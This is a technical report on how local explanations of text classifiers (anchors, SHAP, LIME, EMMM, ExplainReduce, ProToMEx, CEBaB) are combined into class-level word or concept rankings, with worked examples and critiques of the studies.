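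Unlike subtraction, consistency weighting multiplies a word's score by the same factor in every class, so the factor doesn't show which class the word belongs to. "Love" has little influence on Negative, but because it is concentrated in one class, it keeps a fifth of its root score in both. It would get 0.03 on the Negative list, more than "film" with 0.02, even though its relative influence on Negative is zero.

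With many classes, the two approaches also differ on words that a few related classes share. "Player" might be equally important for hockey and baseball and irrelevant to the other 18 newsgroups. Subtraction gives it a score of zero for both sports. If the highest entropy corresponds to an even spread over all 20 classes, it keeps 77% of its root score under the weighting. Subtraction suits an auditor who wants to know what separates hockey from baseball, but an auditor who wants to know what the classifier uses to recognise hockey would miss an important word by using it.

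### Anchors

Deletion shows whether a prediction needs a word. An anchor is a word that is nearly enough for the prediction by itself. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, define a word $w$ at position $i$ of document $d$ as an anchor if

$$\Pr_{x\sim\Delta_d}\left[f(x)=f(d)\mid (w,i)\in x\right]\ge\tau.$$

Here $f$ gives the predicted label and $\Delta_d$ produces random variations of the document. The label must stay the same in at least a share $\tau$ of the variations that keep the word. The Anchor program makes these variations by hiding some of the other words and filling the gaps with a small language model, so the texts read more naturally than texts with deletions. If a review stays Negative in nearly all the variations that contain "inedible", "inedible" is an anchor.

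The definition of an anchor is less useful for a default label. If a classifier labels almost any comment Clean, nearly every variation of a comment will keep that label, so even "the" can qualify as an anchor for Clean.

To score a word for a class, Mor and colleagues count the occurrences in which it is an anchor, $A^+$, and those in which it isn't, $A^-$. LIME's root rule becomes $\sqrt{A^+}$, and the average becomes $A^+/(A^++A^-)$. A very common word can be an anchor many times by chance, which gives it a high root score. A word that occurs once and happens to be an anchor gets the highest possible average.

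Their alternative assumes that documents arise from two unknown word distributions. Positions without an anchor draw their words from a background distribution $p$. Positions marked as anchors draw from a distribution of real anchor words, $q$, with probability $\alpha$. With probability $1-\alpha$ the mark is a mistake and the word comes from the background. The values of $p$ and $q$ that make the observed documents most likely give each word the score

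$$\tilde q(w)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^+(w')}-\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)\frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^-(w')}.$$

The formula compares a word's share of all anchor occurrences with its share of all other occurrences. At $\alpha=1$ the second share drops out and the ranking is the same as the root rule's. Mor and colleagues use $\alpha=0.5$, which doubles the first share and subtracts the second. Some scores are then negative, so they add a smoothing step that makes every score a valid probability without changing the ranking.

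Three words with invented counts show the effect, assuming 1,000 anchor occurrences and 20,000 other occurrences in the class as a whole.

| Word | As an anchor | Not as an anchor | Root | Average | Probabilistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 30 | 1,500 | **5.5** | 0.02 | -0.015 |
| broke | 20 | 30 | 4.5 | 0.40 | **0.039** |
| mouths | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | **1.00** | 0.002 |

Mor and colleagues tested the rules on two sets of tweets labelled by sentiment and two sets of Amazon reviews labelled as spam or genuine, all with texts of at most 200 characters. The classifiers were logistic regression, BERT and the related model DeBERTa. For each class, the researchers removed the top 20 words from the documents and measured the average fall in the class probability.

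The average did worst, although it had done well in the 2019 experiment. The results differ because the tests removed words differently. Van der Linden and colleagues removed up to 20 or 50 words from every text, while Mor and colleagues removed only the 20 top words of the class and left texts without those words unchanged. Rare words such as "narrower" and "tipping", which headed the average's list for genuine toy reviews, occur in too few texts for their removal to lower the class probability much. The average can therefore be a good guide to which words matter within a text but still produce a poor list for a class.

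The probabilistic score had the steepest initial fall, but the root rule and consistency weighting came close to it. Consistency weighting had little to correct, because most anchors occurred in only one class. The case for the new score therefore depends largely on comparing the lists of top-ranked words by eye. For genuine toy reviews, the root rule's top ten included "it", "the", "to", "this" and "was". The probabilistic score kept "it" but replaced the other four with "would", "waste", "only" and "price". An auditor may well prefer the second list, but deleting common function words from the first could give much of the same improvement.

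Mor and colleagues also changed texts to see whether the listed words affect predictions. They added a short sentence containing a top word for one class to every document of the opposite class, then replaced the word with a neutral one:

| Added sentence | Fall in accuracy with the top word | Fall with the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| It is just a *small* (usual) item. | 60% | 8% |
| People should *support* (back) others more. | 62% | 1% |
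| That game's theme is *love* (animals). | 44% | 6% |

This is stronger evidence than a removal test, because it shows that a word from the list can mislead the classifier in texts where it didn't occur before. It doesn't show that the probabilistic score is better than the root rule, because "support" is near the top of both lists for the tweets. Mor and colleagues also wrote the sentences by hand, so we don't know how large the effect is for an average word on the list.

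Anchors are expensive to compute. Running the published program on 10,000 documents took almost two days, and more than an hour after ordinary improvements to the code. Mor and colleagues made the calculation up to 30 times faster with several changes:

- The program starts with the documents that the classifier labels most confidently and updates the top 20 as it goes, so a user can stop early.
- It skips any word that couldn't reach the top 20 even if all its remaining occurrences were anchors. This saves 30% to 40% of the time.
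- It fills each gap from the 50 most likely words instead of 500, which often improved the results as well.
- It accepts less certainty about each single anchor, because the ranking combines many of them.

Together, these changes cut the time from hours to minutes on a machine with eight GPUs, usually with a small loss of quality. About 80% of the top words stayed the same.

### What a small average proves

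An auditor can't conclude from a word's near-zero score that a classifier ignores the word, because it may still decide a few predictions. The film review whose classification seemed to depend on "there" is an example.

A feature can affect a model's output even if its SHAP value is exactly zero in every document. Many tools rank features by their mean absolute SHAP value or a similar average. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *Summarize with Caution*, call such rankings "makeshift" because local methods are not designed to describe a model's overall behaviour. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a small average does not guarantee that a feature can be safely ignored. Their counterexample is a function of two features whose data points all lie on a ring. The first feature clearly affects the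 output on the ring, yet its SHAP value is zero at every data point.

A smaller version, constructed for this report, shows how this can happen. Features A and B each take the values 0, 1 and 2. The model gives an output for all nine combinations, but only the four in bold occur in the data, once each.

| | B = 0 | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.80 | **0.40** | 0.80 |
| A = 1 | **0.50** | 0.50 | **0.50** |
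| A = 2 | 0.20 | **0.60** | 0.20 |

When B is 1, changing A from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0.40 to 0.60, so the model depends on A. To compute A's SHAP value at the point A = 0, B = 1, one averages its contribution over both orders of arrival:

1. If A arrives first, B is still unknown and takes its values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The expected output for A = 0 is then 0.60. The base value is 0.50, so A contributes +0.10.
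2. If B arrives first, the expected output for B = 1 is 0.50. Adding A = 0 gives the actual output of 0.40, so A contributes -0.10.

The two contributions cancel, as they do at A = 2. At the other two points, both contributions are zero. Taking absolute values before averaging over documents doesn't help, because the contributions cancel within each explanation. The cancellation depends on the corner values 0.80 and 0.20, which are outputs for combinations that never occur in the data but enter the SHAP calculation.

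Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling the data before computing SHAP values. They shuffle each column separately in a table with one row per example and one column per feature. This breaks the links between the features, so any combination of their values can occur. In the small example, A's SHAP value is 0.20 or -0.20 in the corners, and its mean absolute value over the shuffled data is 0.05 instead of zero.

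They prove that a small value is informative under the following conditions:

- The model's output lies between 0 and 1.
- The SHAP values use the shuffled distribution both for computing each value and for averaging.
- The mean absolute value for the feature is at most $\varepsilon$.

There is then a function $g$ that doesn't use the feature and is close to the model $f$ on the shuffled data:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-g(x))^2\right]<d^2\varepsilon,$$

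where $d$ is the number of features. A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, the usual program for estimating SHAP values, with an additional error term for the limited sample. It holds even if KernelSHAP's estimates are far from the true SHAP values.

The factor $d^2$ makes the guarantee weak when there are many features. With 100 features and a mean value of 0.0001, the bound is 1, which holds for any two functions with outputs between 0 and 1. To guarantee a mean squared error below 0.01, the mean value would have to be below 0.000001. The bound applies to shuffled data, so the error on real examples could be larger.

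The remedy is harder to use on text. Shuffling a table of word occurrences would combine "not" from one review with "delicious" from another, and would leave no word order for a neural network to process. The method suits classifiers that use only word counts or other tables. An auditor of a neural text classifier still has to test individual words in realistic sentences.

### Choosing one set of features

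A list of scores describes words one at a time, even when the classifier responds to combinations. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, look for a small set of features that together almost determine the prediction. The relevance of a set $K$ is

$$\Pr_{x\sim D,\;z\sim D(\cdot\mid z_K=x_K)}\left[f(x)=f(z)\right].$$

One estimates it by drawing a random input $x$ and a second input $z$ that matches $x$ on the features in $K$ but is otherwise random, then recording how often the classifier gives both the same label. In their example, a bank's model decides on loans from age, income and debt-to-income ratio. Income alone may determine the decision for one applicant, while reliably predicting decisions across all applicants may require both income and debt-to-income ratio.

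Suppose a classifier labels a review Negative if it contains exactly one of the words "not" and "bad", and Positive if it contains both or neither. If each word independently occurs in half the reviews, knowing whether a review contains one of them leaves both labels equally likely, so the relevance of either word alone is 0.5, while the relevance of the pair is 1. An average of deletion effects would rank both words highest, but it wouldn't show that they determine the label only in combination.

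The example also shows why a greedy search, which adds the single most useful feature at each step, can fail. Neither word improves the relevance by itself, so the search may start with an irrelevant word. Koriche and Bounia instead write the classifier as a weighted sum of simple functions, each of which depends on one group of features. For the review classifier, all the weight is on the function of "not" and "bad" together. Their algorithm queries the classifier with pairs of inputs that share some values, estimates how much weight is in each branch of possible functions, and drops the branches with little weight. It then uses the remaining functions to choose the set $K$.

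With high probability, the resulting set's relevance is within a chosen margin of the best possible for its size. In experiments with neural networks, the algorithm found the best set more often than a greedy search did, especially as the permitted size grew. The guarantee requires two labels, features with a limited number of values, and unrestricted queries to the classifier. The features must also be independent of one another, with every combination possible, which isn't true of words in real texts.

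A short set of words would also explain little about most text classifiers. Suppose five words occur in only 10% of reviews and fully determine the label of those reviews, while the other 90% are evenly divided between Positive and Negative. The relevance of the set is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, barely better than no explanation. Larger sets would have higher relevance, but the running time grows steeply with set size. The approach therefore suits models with a few dozen features better than models that take free text as input. It also gives one set for the whole model and doesn't show which words support which label, so it can't replace separate lists for Toxic and Clean.

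## Machine-written dialogue: what one list per class leaves out

A class-level list gives each word a single score, which can hide opposite effects in different kinds of document. Suppose a detector sorts customers' chat messages into Human and Machine and has labelled 100 messages Machine. Half are requests and half are goodbyes. The word "thanks" occurs once in every message, but it supports the Machine label in the requests (0.60) and opposes it in the goodbyes (-0.60). The table compares "thanks" with three words that each have the same score in every message.

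| Word | Score in requests | Score in goodbyes | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Mean of positive parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thanks | 0.60 | -0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| kindly | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| options | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The signed mean makes "thanks" look as irrelevant as "the". The mean absolute value ranks it equally with "kindly", a strong Machine word. The mean of positive parts, which T-EBAnO uses for absolute influence, makes it look like a moderate Machine word such as "options".

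Someone with all three averages could work out that "thanks" has both positive and negative scores, but not that the sign depends on the kind of message. The averages would be the same if "thanks" scored 0.60 in half the requests and half the goodbyes, and -0.60 in the rest. Only separate averages for requests and goodbyes show this dependence.

### Grouping by what a message does

In *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) compute separate scores of this kind. Their system, EMMM, is built to detect language models posing as customers, using only the customer's side of a conversation. They used two datasets. The first, SPADE, contains human conversations about hotels, along with conversations in which two language models play the customer and the booking system. The second combines human travel conversations from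 the Frames collection with 1,364 machine-written counterparts that they generated.

EMMM groups words by dialogue act, which is what part of a message does, such as asking for a price or stating a preferred area. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model lists the dialogue acts in each message. EMMM drops specific values, so "a hotel in the west" and "a hotel in the centre" both count as stating an area.
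2. A second model compares each word's vector with those of the acts and assigns the word to the closest act, or to several if they are about equally close.
3. A variant of SHAP scores each word's contribution to the Machine or Human label. A phrase gets the average score of its words.
4. For every act, EMMM combines the scores into one list for Machine and one for Human.
5. When a new message arrives, EMMM looks up the lists for its acts and adds up the scores of any phrase that is on more than one list.

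Yuan and colleagues tried two formulas for step 4. Both use a Machine collection of words with positive scores and a Human collection of words with negative scores. Only the sign of a score matters, so an occurrence with a score of 0.01 counts as much as one with 0.60. The first formula is the anchor aggregation by Mor and colleagues, with a word's frequency in a collection replacing its number of anchors.

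The second is a log-odds ratio with a Dirichlet prior. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) developed this method in *Fightin' Words* to find the words that distinguish Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches. In speeches about abortion, the plain difference in word shares ranked "to" and "the" near the top, because even small relative differences are large in absolute terms for common words. Ratios instead favoured rare words such as "bankruptcy". Deleting function words in advance was not a solution, because it would also remove "her", which has political content in this debate.

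Their remedy adds imaginary occurrences to the real counts. Let $y^M_w$ and $y^H_w$ be the counts of word $w$ in the Machine and Human collections, and let $n^M$ and $n^H$ be the total numbers of words. The log-odds ratio is

$$\delta_w=\log\frac{y^M_w+\alpha_w}{n^M+\alpha_0-y^M_w-\alpha_w}-\log\frac{y^H_w+\alpha_w}{n^H+\alpha_0-y^H_w-\alpha_w},$$

where $\alpha_w$ is the number of imaginary occurrences of the word and $\alpha_0$ is their total over all words. An informative prior makes $\alpha_w$ proportional to how common the word is in general. Adding the same number to both counts pulls the ratio towards no difference, and the pull is strongest when there are few real occurrences. Monroe and colleagues also divide by the estimated standard error:

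$$z_w=\frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y^M_w+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y^H_w+\alpha_w}}}.$$

The next table applies this to invented counts from two collections of 10,000 words each. It uses 1,000 imaginary occurrences, divided among the words according to their share of the combined collections.

| Word | Machine count | Human count | Difference in counts | Log-odds ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
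| the | 600 | 500 | **100** | 0.18 | 3.0 |
| any | 120 | 40 | 80 | 0.99 | **5.8** |
| itinerary | 3 | 0 | 3 | **3.04** | 1.2 |

"Any" ranks first only by z-score, which accounts for both how lopsided the counts are and how much evidence there is. For their word clouds, Yuan and colleagues instead weight the log-odds ratio by frequency, which also gives rare words less weight.

Neither formula alone detects when a word has opposite effects in different groups of messages. In the first example, "thanks" would appear 50 times in each collection, and its log-odds ratio over all messages would be near zero. If the ratio were computed separately for requests and goodbyes, it would be strongly positive in one group and strongly negative in the other.

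### Did grouping help?

Yuan and colleagues compared the grouped lists with lists for the whole dataset by deleting up to 20 top-ranked words from each message. Like Mor and colleagues, they measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. The grouped lists produced larger falls in all eight combinations of two datasets, two classes and two formulas, each with p < 0.05 on a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The paper shows the size of the gain only as curves, without numerical effect sizes. With many messages, even a small difference can reach p < 0.05.

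The test also favours grouping because it deletes only listed words. The machine-written travel messages average 14 words, and a list chosen for a message's dialogue acts is likely to contain more of those words than a general list does. Suppose the grouped list contains four words of a message and the general list contains one, and deleting each word lowers the probability by 0.05. The probability then falls by 0.20 with the grouped list and 0.05 with the general list, even if every word has the same effect in all dialogue acts.

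Yuan and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why the falls were smaller for messages labelled Human. Human language varies more, so any one message contains fewer of the top 20 words. It would be fairer to delete the same number of words under both rankings. If the general list shared too few words with a message, the experimenter would continue down the full ranking, as van der Linden and colleagues did.

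The published example shows that the lists differ between acts, but it doesn't show any word supporting Machine in one act and Human in another. In messages that state travel needs, phrases such as "any options?" and "any recommendations?" supported Machine, while "my wife" and "friends" supported Human. One could measure how often cancellation occurs by counting the words that clearly support different classes in different acts, using scores that EMMM already stores.

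In the user study, 13 people each judged four examples, and they preferred EMMM's explanation in 69% of the 52 responses. The share was 71% among people who did not know how AI models make decisions and 67% among those who did. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as a stronger preference among non-experts, but the percentages match 20 of 28 and 16 of 24 responses, so one changed answer in the first group would nearly close the gap.

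The study also provides little evidence about grouping. Both versions showed the message with its words coloured by score, but the simpler one listed the scores, while EMMM's report had explanatory sentences and word clouds. Either the sentences or the word clouds could account for the preference. To isolate the effect of grouping, the two versions would have to differ only in whether the word clouds came from the message's acts or the whole dataset.

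### A few local models instead of an average

EMMM needs its groups in advance. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) finds groups from the local explanations instead. The method requires explanations that can make predictions, such as LIME's linear models. LIME fits each model around one example, but the model may also predict the classifier's output for others. ExplainReduce looks for a small set of local models that together predict the output for as many examples as possible.

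If a set $S$ contains some of the local models $g_i$, its coverage is the share of the $n$ examples for which at least one model in the set has an error of at most $\varepsilon$:

$$C(S,\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\left|\left\{j:\min_{i\in S}\ell\bigl(g_i(x_j),\hat y_j\bigr)\le\varepsilon\right\}\right|.$$

Here $\hat y_j$ is the classifier's output for example $x_j$, and $\ell$ measures the error. The program builds the set one model at a time by greedy search, which always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage for a set of that size. Seppäläinen and colleagues recommend a version that gives equal weight to coverage and to reducing the average error. The program then assigns each example to the model in the set that fits it best, so the examples form groups without anyone naming them beforehand.

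One model might give "thanks" a weight of 0.60 and fit the requests, while another might give it a weight of -0.60 and fit the goodbyes. Keeping both models would cover all 100 messages, but averaging them would give the word a weight of zero, which fits neither group.

Seppäläinen and colleagues tested ExplainReduce on data generated from four clusters, each with its own linear rule. The method assigned most examples to the right rule and recovered the rules' weights well. On many of the twelve datasets in the main experiments, five local models predicted the classifier's output about as well as 500 did, and sometimes better. On census data about income, however, a single linear model for the whole dataset had a lower average error on new examples than the full set of local models, although it was accurate enough for only about 60% of cases. A small set of local models is therefore worth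 comparing with one simple model before anyone concludes that the class contains several distinct groups.

All twelve datasets are tables, on subjects such as air quality, used cars and particle collisions. The one closest to text describes each of 4,601 emails by 57 features. These results don't carry over directly to raw text, because every row of a table has the same columns but two reviews may have hardly any words in common. A LIME model for a review that complains about "rude" staff has weights only for the words in that review, so it can predict little about a review of "bland" food. ExplainReduce also assigns a new example to the model of its nearest neighbour, so using it on text requires choosing how to measure similarity. T-EBAnO's nPIR scores don't fit the method at all, because they measure the effects of deletions and make no predictions for other documents.

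One possible adaptation is to describe every document by the same features, such as the presence of 200 common words or 50 topics, and fit the local models to those features. The results would depend on which features were chosen, and the adaptation would need its own test against a text classifier.

### Several profiles for one class

*ProToMEx* shows the variety within a class by describing it with several combinations of features. A bank's model might reject some applicants for low income and high debt, and others for an unstable employment history. A single ranking of features would merge the two reasons, but ProToMEx is meant to list them as separate profiles.

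ProToMEx uses Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), a text analysis method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. ProToMEx turns each row of a table into an artificial document whose "words" are feature values, such as an income within a certain range, and the label the classifier assigned. The more common a value is within the predicted class, the more often the document repeats it. LDA then groups the words into topics, and the topics in which "rejected" is prominent become the profiles of the Rejected class.

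The tests used nine artificial tables with known patterns and four public ones, on loans, lung cancer, wine and air quality. The method recovered the patterns less well when there were more of them. With ten features and two classes, the similarity between the topics and the true patterns, on a scale from 0 to about 1, was 0.82 for four patterns, 0.66 for ten and 0.62 for twenty. Topics often contained the true pattern plus extra features.

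The way ProToMEx builds its documents may contribute to this. If most accepted and most rejected loan applicants rent their homes, "rents" will be common in the documents for both classes. It can then enter a profile even if the classifier ignores it. The artificial tables test whether topics match the patterns that generated the data, which may differ from what the classifier learned. In about four fifths of the lung cancer cases, ProToMEx missed at least three of the roughly ten features that SHAP rated influential. SHAP is not a perfect standard, but a disagreement this large needs an explanation.

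LDA was designed for text, so it would be easy to run on real documents with their predicted labels, but it would mostly find what the documents are about. Among Toxic comments, it might produce a topic on elections and one on immigration without showing that either subject influenced the classifier. Using only the words from each comment's most influential cluster would tie the topics more closely to the model, but short comments would then supply very few words, and nobody has yet shown that LDA recovers known patterns from such input.

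### The cost of smaller groups

Splitting a class leaves fewer documents for estimating each score. If the documents are independent and equally variable, dividing them into ten equal groups multiplies the standard error of each average by about 3.2, the square root of ten.

In T-EBAnO's film review experiment, one occurrence of a word could add at most 0.005 to its absolute influence on Negative. In a group of 20 reviews, it could add up to 0.05, which is as much as the relative influence of "awful" on Negative. Ten groups also produce ten lists, and a word could top any of them by chance.

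The log-odds ratio has a partial safeguard against small counts. Suppose "any" occurs 12 times in the Machine collection for one dialogue act and four times in the Human collection, with 1,000 words in each, which is the same imbalance as before on a tenth of the data. With the same prior, the log-odds ratio falls from 0.99 to 0.51 and the z-score from 5.8 to 1.4, though the standard error is rough for such small counts. The word no longer stands out, which is sensible for 16 occurrences, but a real difference of this size would also go unnoticed.

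Excluding rare words is a cruder safeguard. Mor and colleagues drop words that occur fewer than five times, with little loss in their experiments on whole classes. The same threshold is much stricter in small groups. A word that occurs 20 times, spread evenly over ten groups, occurs only twice in each and would disappear from every list. Monroe and colleagues add that a threshold often just fills the top of a ranking with words that barely pass it.

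A better compromise is to start from the class average and let a group depart from it only as evidence accumulates. For a word with a class average of 0.30, one could treat that average as 20 imaginary occurrences. A group with five real occurrences averaging -0.60 would then score

$$\frac{5\times(-0.60)+20\times0.30}{5+20}=0.12,$$

while 100 such occurrences would bring the score to -0.45. The number 20 is a choice, but this at least prevents a handful of messages from reversing a word's score.

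The choice of groups matters even more than their size. If the detector's operator had divided the first example into messages about hotels and trains, with equal numbers of requests and goodbyes in each group, "thanks" would still average zero in both. The two lists would look alike, and the split would stay hidden. Dialogue acts suit booking conversations, and Yuan and colleagues suggest topics for longer texts. For toxic comments, an auditor might separate insults aimed at another reader from remarks about a social group. No grouping will help much with a class like Clean, where most comments have no influential words.

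A useful grouping should also do more than reproduce the class labels. Dialogue acts meet this requirement fairly well. A detector given only the acts of a single message had a macro-F1 of 0.64 on the hotel data and 0.74 on the travel data, while one given the words reached 0.92 and 0.98. The acts partly predict whether a human or a machine wrote a message, but each act still contains plenty of writing from both to compare.

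Assigning documents to groups takes time and can introduce errors. EMMM's full pipeline took 2.2 seconds per hotel message and 4.7 per travel message, and identifying the dialogue acts was the slowest step in both cases. If that step confuses requests with goodbyes, the scores for the two get mixed together again.

ExplainReduce and ProToMEx don't require groups to be named in advance, but users still have to choose how many models or topics to keep and interpret the unnamed groups. Someone who tries several numbers and keeps the most interesting result may have found a pattern that arose by chance. An auditor can guard against this by choosing the groups on one half of the documents and computing the word scores on the other half.

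An auditor can also limit the work by splitting only words with a high mean absolute value and a signed mean near zero, because their large effects cancel out. For "thanks", reading a few messages with the highest and lowest scores would suggest the division into requests and goodbyes, which the auditor could then test on the remaining messages.

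## Concepts larger than words, and tests of their causal effect

Even when a class is split into groups of documents, the explanation still relies on single words, and words match ideas poorly. In T-EBAnO's film review experiment, "great", "love", "good" and "best" all express praise. Each had far less relative influence on Positive than "film", but their combined score of 0.58 is well above the 0.35 for "film". Conversely, the score of "like" for each class combines uses as different as "I like this film", "films like this" and "it felt like a waste of time".

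Adding up the scores of related words gives only a rough estimate of a concept's influence, because T-EBAnO gives every word in a cluster the cluster's full nPIR. If "good" and "great" share a cluster with a score of 0.9, the total for praise is 1.8, even though both scores come from the same deletion. An analyst could avoid this by deleting all the words for one idea together and counting the effect once, but would first have to decide which words belong to the idea. This would still not separate the different meanings of "like".

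Phrases separate some of those meanings. In *SELFEXPLAIN*, Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021) built a classifier that explains its predictions with every phrase in a sentence's grammatical structure. It scores each phrase by comparing the probability of the predicted label for the whole text with an estimate that leaves out the phrase's contribution. For a review that mentions "the good soup", it also retrieves related phrases from the training data, such as "great food" and "excellent taste", which brings together different words for one idea. However, it chooses these phrases because their internal vectors resemble that of the whole review, which doesn't show how much they influenced the label.

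### Keywords that the network groups itself

The Abstraction-Aggregation Network learns groups of keywords while it learns to classify. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, gave it two attention layers. An attention layer assigns weights that sum to one and uses them to average a set of vectors. The first layer has several units, ten in the main experiments, and unit $k$ gives word $t$ the weight

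$$\alpha_{k,t}=\frac{\exp(g_k\cdot h_t)}{\sum_{\tau}\exp(g_k\cdot h_\tau)}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the word's vector in its context, and $g_k$ is a learned vector that acts as the centre of a cluster. The second layer weights the ten resulting averages and combines them into one vector for the document. Training penalizes overlap between the words that different units select. Randomly switching off second-layer weights prevents one unit from receiving most of the weight. Without this step, a single unit received 82% of the weight for Sports.

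Shi and colleagues score a unit for a class by averaging its second-layer weight over the documents that the network assigned to that class. The table shows four units from a classifier for 50,000 news articles in five categories.

| Unit | Score for Business | Top words in Business | Score for Sports | Top words in Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.168 | economy, retailer, company | 0.176 | quarterback, player, striker |
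| 2 | 0.054 | economist, executive, spokesman | 0.100 | coach, manager, commissioner |
| 9 | 0.086 | boston, massachusetts, cambridge | 0.060 | philadelphia, indianapolis, boston |
| 10 | 0.000 | punctuation, comment, insurance | 0.000 | punctuation, finishes, gymnastics |

Unit 2 groups occupations in both classes and has nearly twice the weight in Sports, a pattern that is hard to see in a list of lemmas. But Shi and colleagues found three of the ten units meaningless, and "banking" and "economic" are near the top of three different Business units. The lists did expose a fault in the data. The word "boston" ranked high for Business because many of the business articles came from *The Boston Globe*.

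Shi and colleagues describe the links between keywords and labels as causal, but attention weights only show how the network mixes its word vectors. As a check, they built a simple classifier from the five highest-weighted words in each document, and it agreed with the network on about 85% of texts. The keywords therefore predict the network's labels, but "boston" could predict Business even if the network reached that label through other words. The groups also come from a network with special layers, so an auditor would have to alter and retrain a classifier already in use to get them.

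### The average causal effect of a concept

A causal test changes the concept and leaves the rest of the text alone. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a restaurant review: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Changing the food from good to bad gives "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter," which still praises the decor. Deleting "excellent" would instead remove the praise for both the food and the decor, and leave an unnatural sentence.

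Suppose $D$ contains pairs of texts, with concept $C$ at value $a$ in one and at value $b$ in the other. The average causal effect of the change on the probability of class $y$ is

$$\text{ACE}_y(C,a\to b)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x_a,x_b)\in D}\bigl[P(y\mid x_b)-P(y\mid x_a)\bigr].$$

If better food changes the probability of Positive by 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 and -0.20 in four reviews, the average effect is 0.20. An auditor can read this directly as a rise of 20 percentage points.

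T-EBAnO's absolute influence can't be read as an average causal effect. It discards negative scores, credits each word with the effect of its whole cluster, and covers only documents that already have the label. It therefore leaves out a Clean comment that would become Toxic if it mentioned a particular group. An average causal effect also compares two specified values of a concept, whereas a deletion doesn't specify the new value. Changing "bad food" to "good food" can have a different effect from removing all mention of the food.

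The average can still hide opposite effects, as the signed mean did for "thanks" in the chat messages. Abraham and colleagues also define an absolute effect, but they average over texts before taking the absolute value, so effects of 0.60 and -0.60 still cancel.

### Restaurant reviews with one aspect rewritten

CEBaB supplied the pairs for such a test on a large scale. Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 real reviews from the booking site OpenTable and proceeded in three steps:

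1. Paid workers rewrote each review to make one aspect positive, negative or unknown, while keeping everything else the same. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise.
2. Five workers labelled the aspects in each text, to check that the edit had worked.
3. Five workers rated each full text from one to five stars.

The result was 15,089 texts. In 99% of the edits, most workers agreed that the aspect had the intended value. Most workers also agreed on a star rating for 88% of the texts.

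Abraham and colleagues then trained BERT to predict the stars and measured how its predictions changed between the paired texts. The next table compares the average changes in BERT's predictions with those in the workers' ratings, both in stars.

| Aspect | Bad to good, workers | Bad to good, BERT | Complaint removed, workers | Complaint removed, BERT | Praise removed, workers | Praise removed, BERT |
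|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 1.00 | -1.02 | -0.82 |
| service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.89 | -0.53 | -0.45 |
| ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.79 | -0.50 | -0.50 |
| noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.44 | -0.47 | -0.23 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of values well aligned. For changes from bad to good, the order of the aspects matches, but for service BERT's rating changed 45% more than the workers' did. The workers' averages cover the whole dataset, so part of the gap could come from comparing different reviews. In both the workers' ratings and BERT's, removing a complaint about service had about twice the effect of removing praise for it. A method that only deletes words can measure these two removals but not the change from bad to good.

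Some edits changed more than one aspect. In one pair, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" became "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The dataset records this as the removal of a complaint about ambiance, and the workers' rating rose from one star to five. The edit replaced the reviewer's overall verdict, so the four-star increase doesn't measure the effect of ambiance alone.

The main purpose of the pairs was to score explanation methods. For every pair, the researchers computed the actual change in BERT's five class probabilities and compared it with the change each method predicted for the same review. They measured the errors with three distances, one for the direction of the change, one for its size and one for both.

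A simple baseline beat almost all the established methods. To estimate the effect of making the food bad in one review, the baseline looks for another real review with bad food and the same values for the other aspects. It then runs BERT on both reviews and takes the difference between the outputs. INLP and S-Learner were the only other methods to reach the best result on any distance. INLP removes a concept from the classifier's internal vectors, and S-Learner fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from all four aspects.

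A cruder method subtracts BERT's average output for reviews with bad food from its average for reviews with good food. If restaurants with good food also tend to have friendly waiters, this method attributes part of the effect of the service to the food. The baseline avoids this error by matching reviews on the other aspects, and S-Learner avoids it by including those aspects in its model.

The comparison was uneven because the baseline and S-Learner received both the direction of the change and predicted labels for the aspects, while some competitors, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, received neither. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that these competitors may have done worse partly because they had less information.

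The errors are also calculated for single reviews, but a class-level explanation needs average effects. If the true effects in two reviews are 0.60 and 0.20, a method that predicts 0.40 for both is wrong by 0.20 each time but right about the average. Abraham and colleagues define a separate error for averages but don't evaluate the methods with it. CEBaB's negative result from 2022 therefore doesn't show which methods estimate class-level effects well.

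### Training concepts to have an effect

People specified the four aspects in CEBaB. Other methods search a classifier's internal vectors for concepts that nobody specified in advance, and such concepts may have little effect on its output. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, give the example of a review that calls a film "a hot mess". Because "hot" often occurs with "mess", a method may find a "weather" concept that correlates with the Negative label. In their illustration, removing "weather" leaves the probability of Negative at 90%, while removing "directing" lowers it to 60%.

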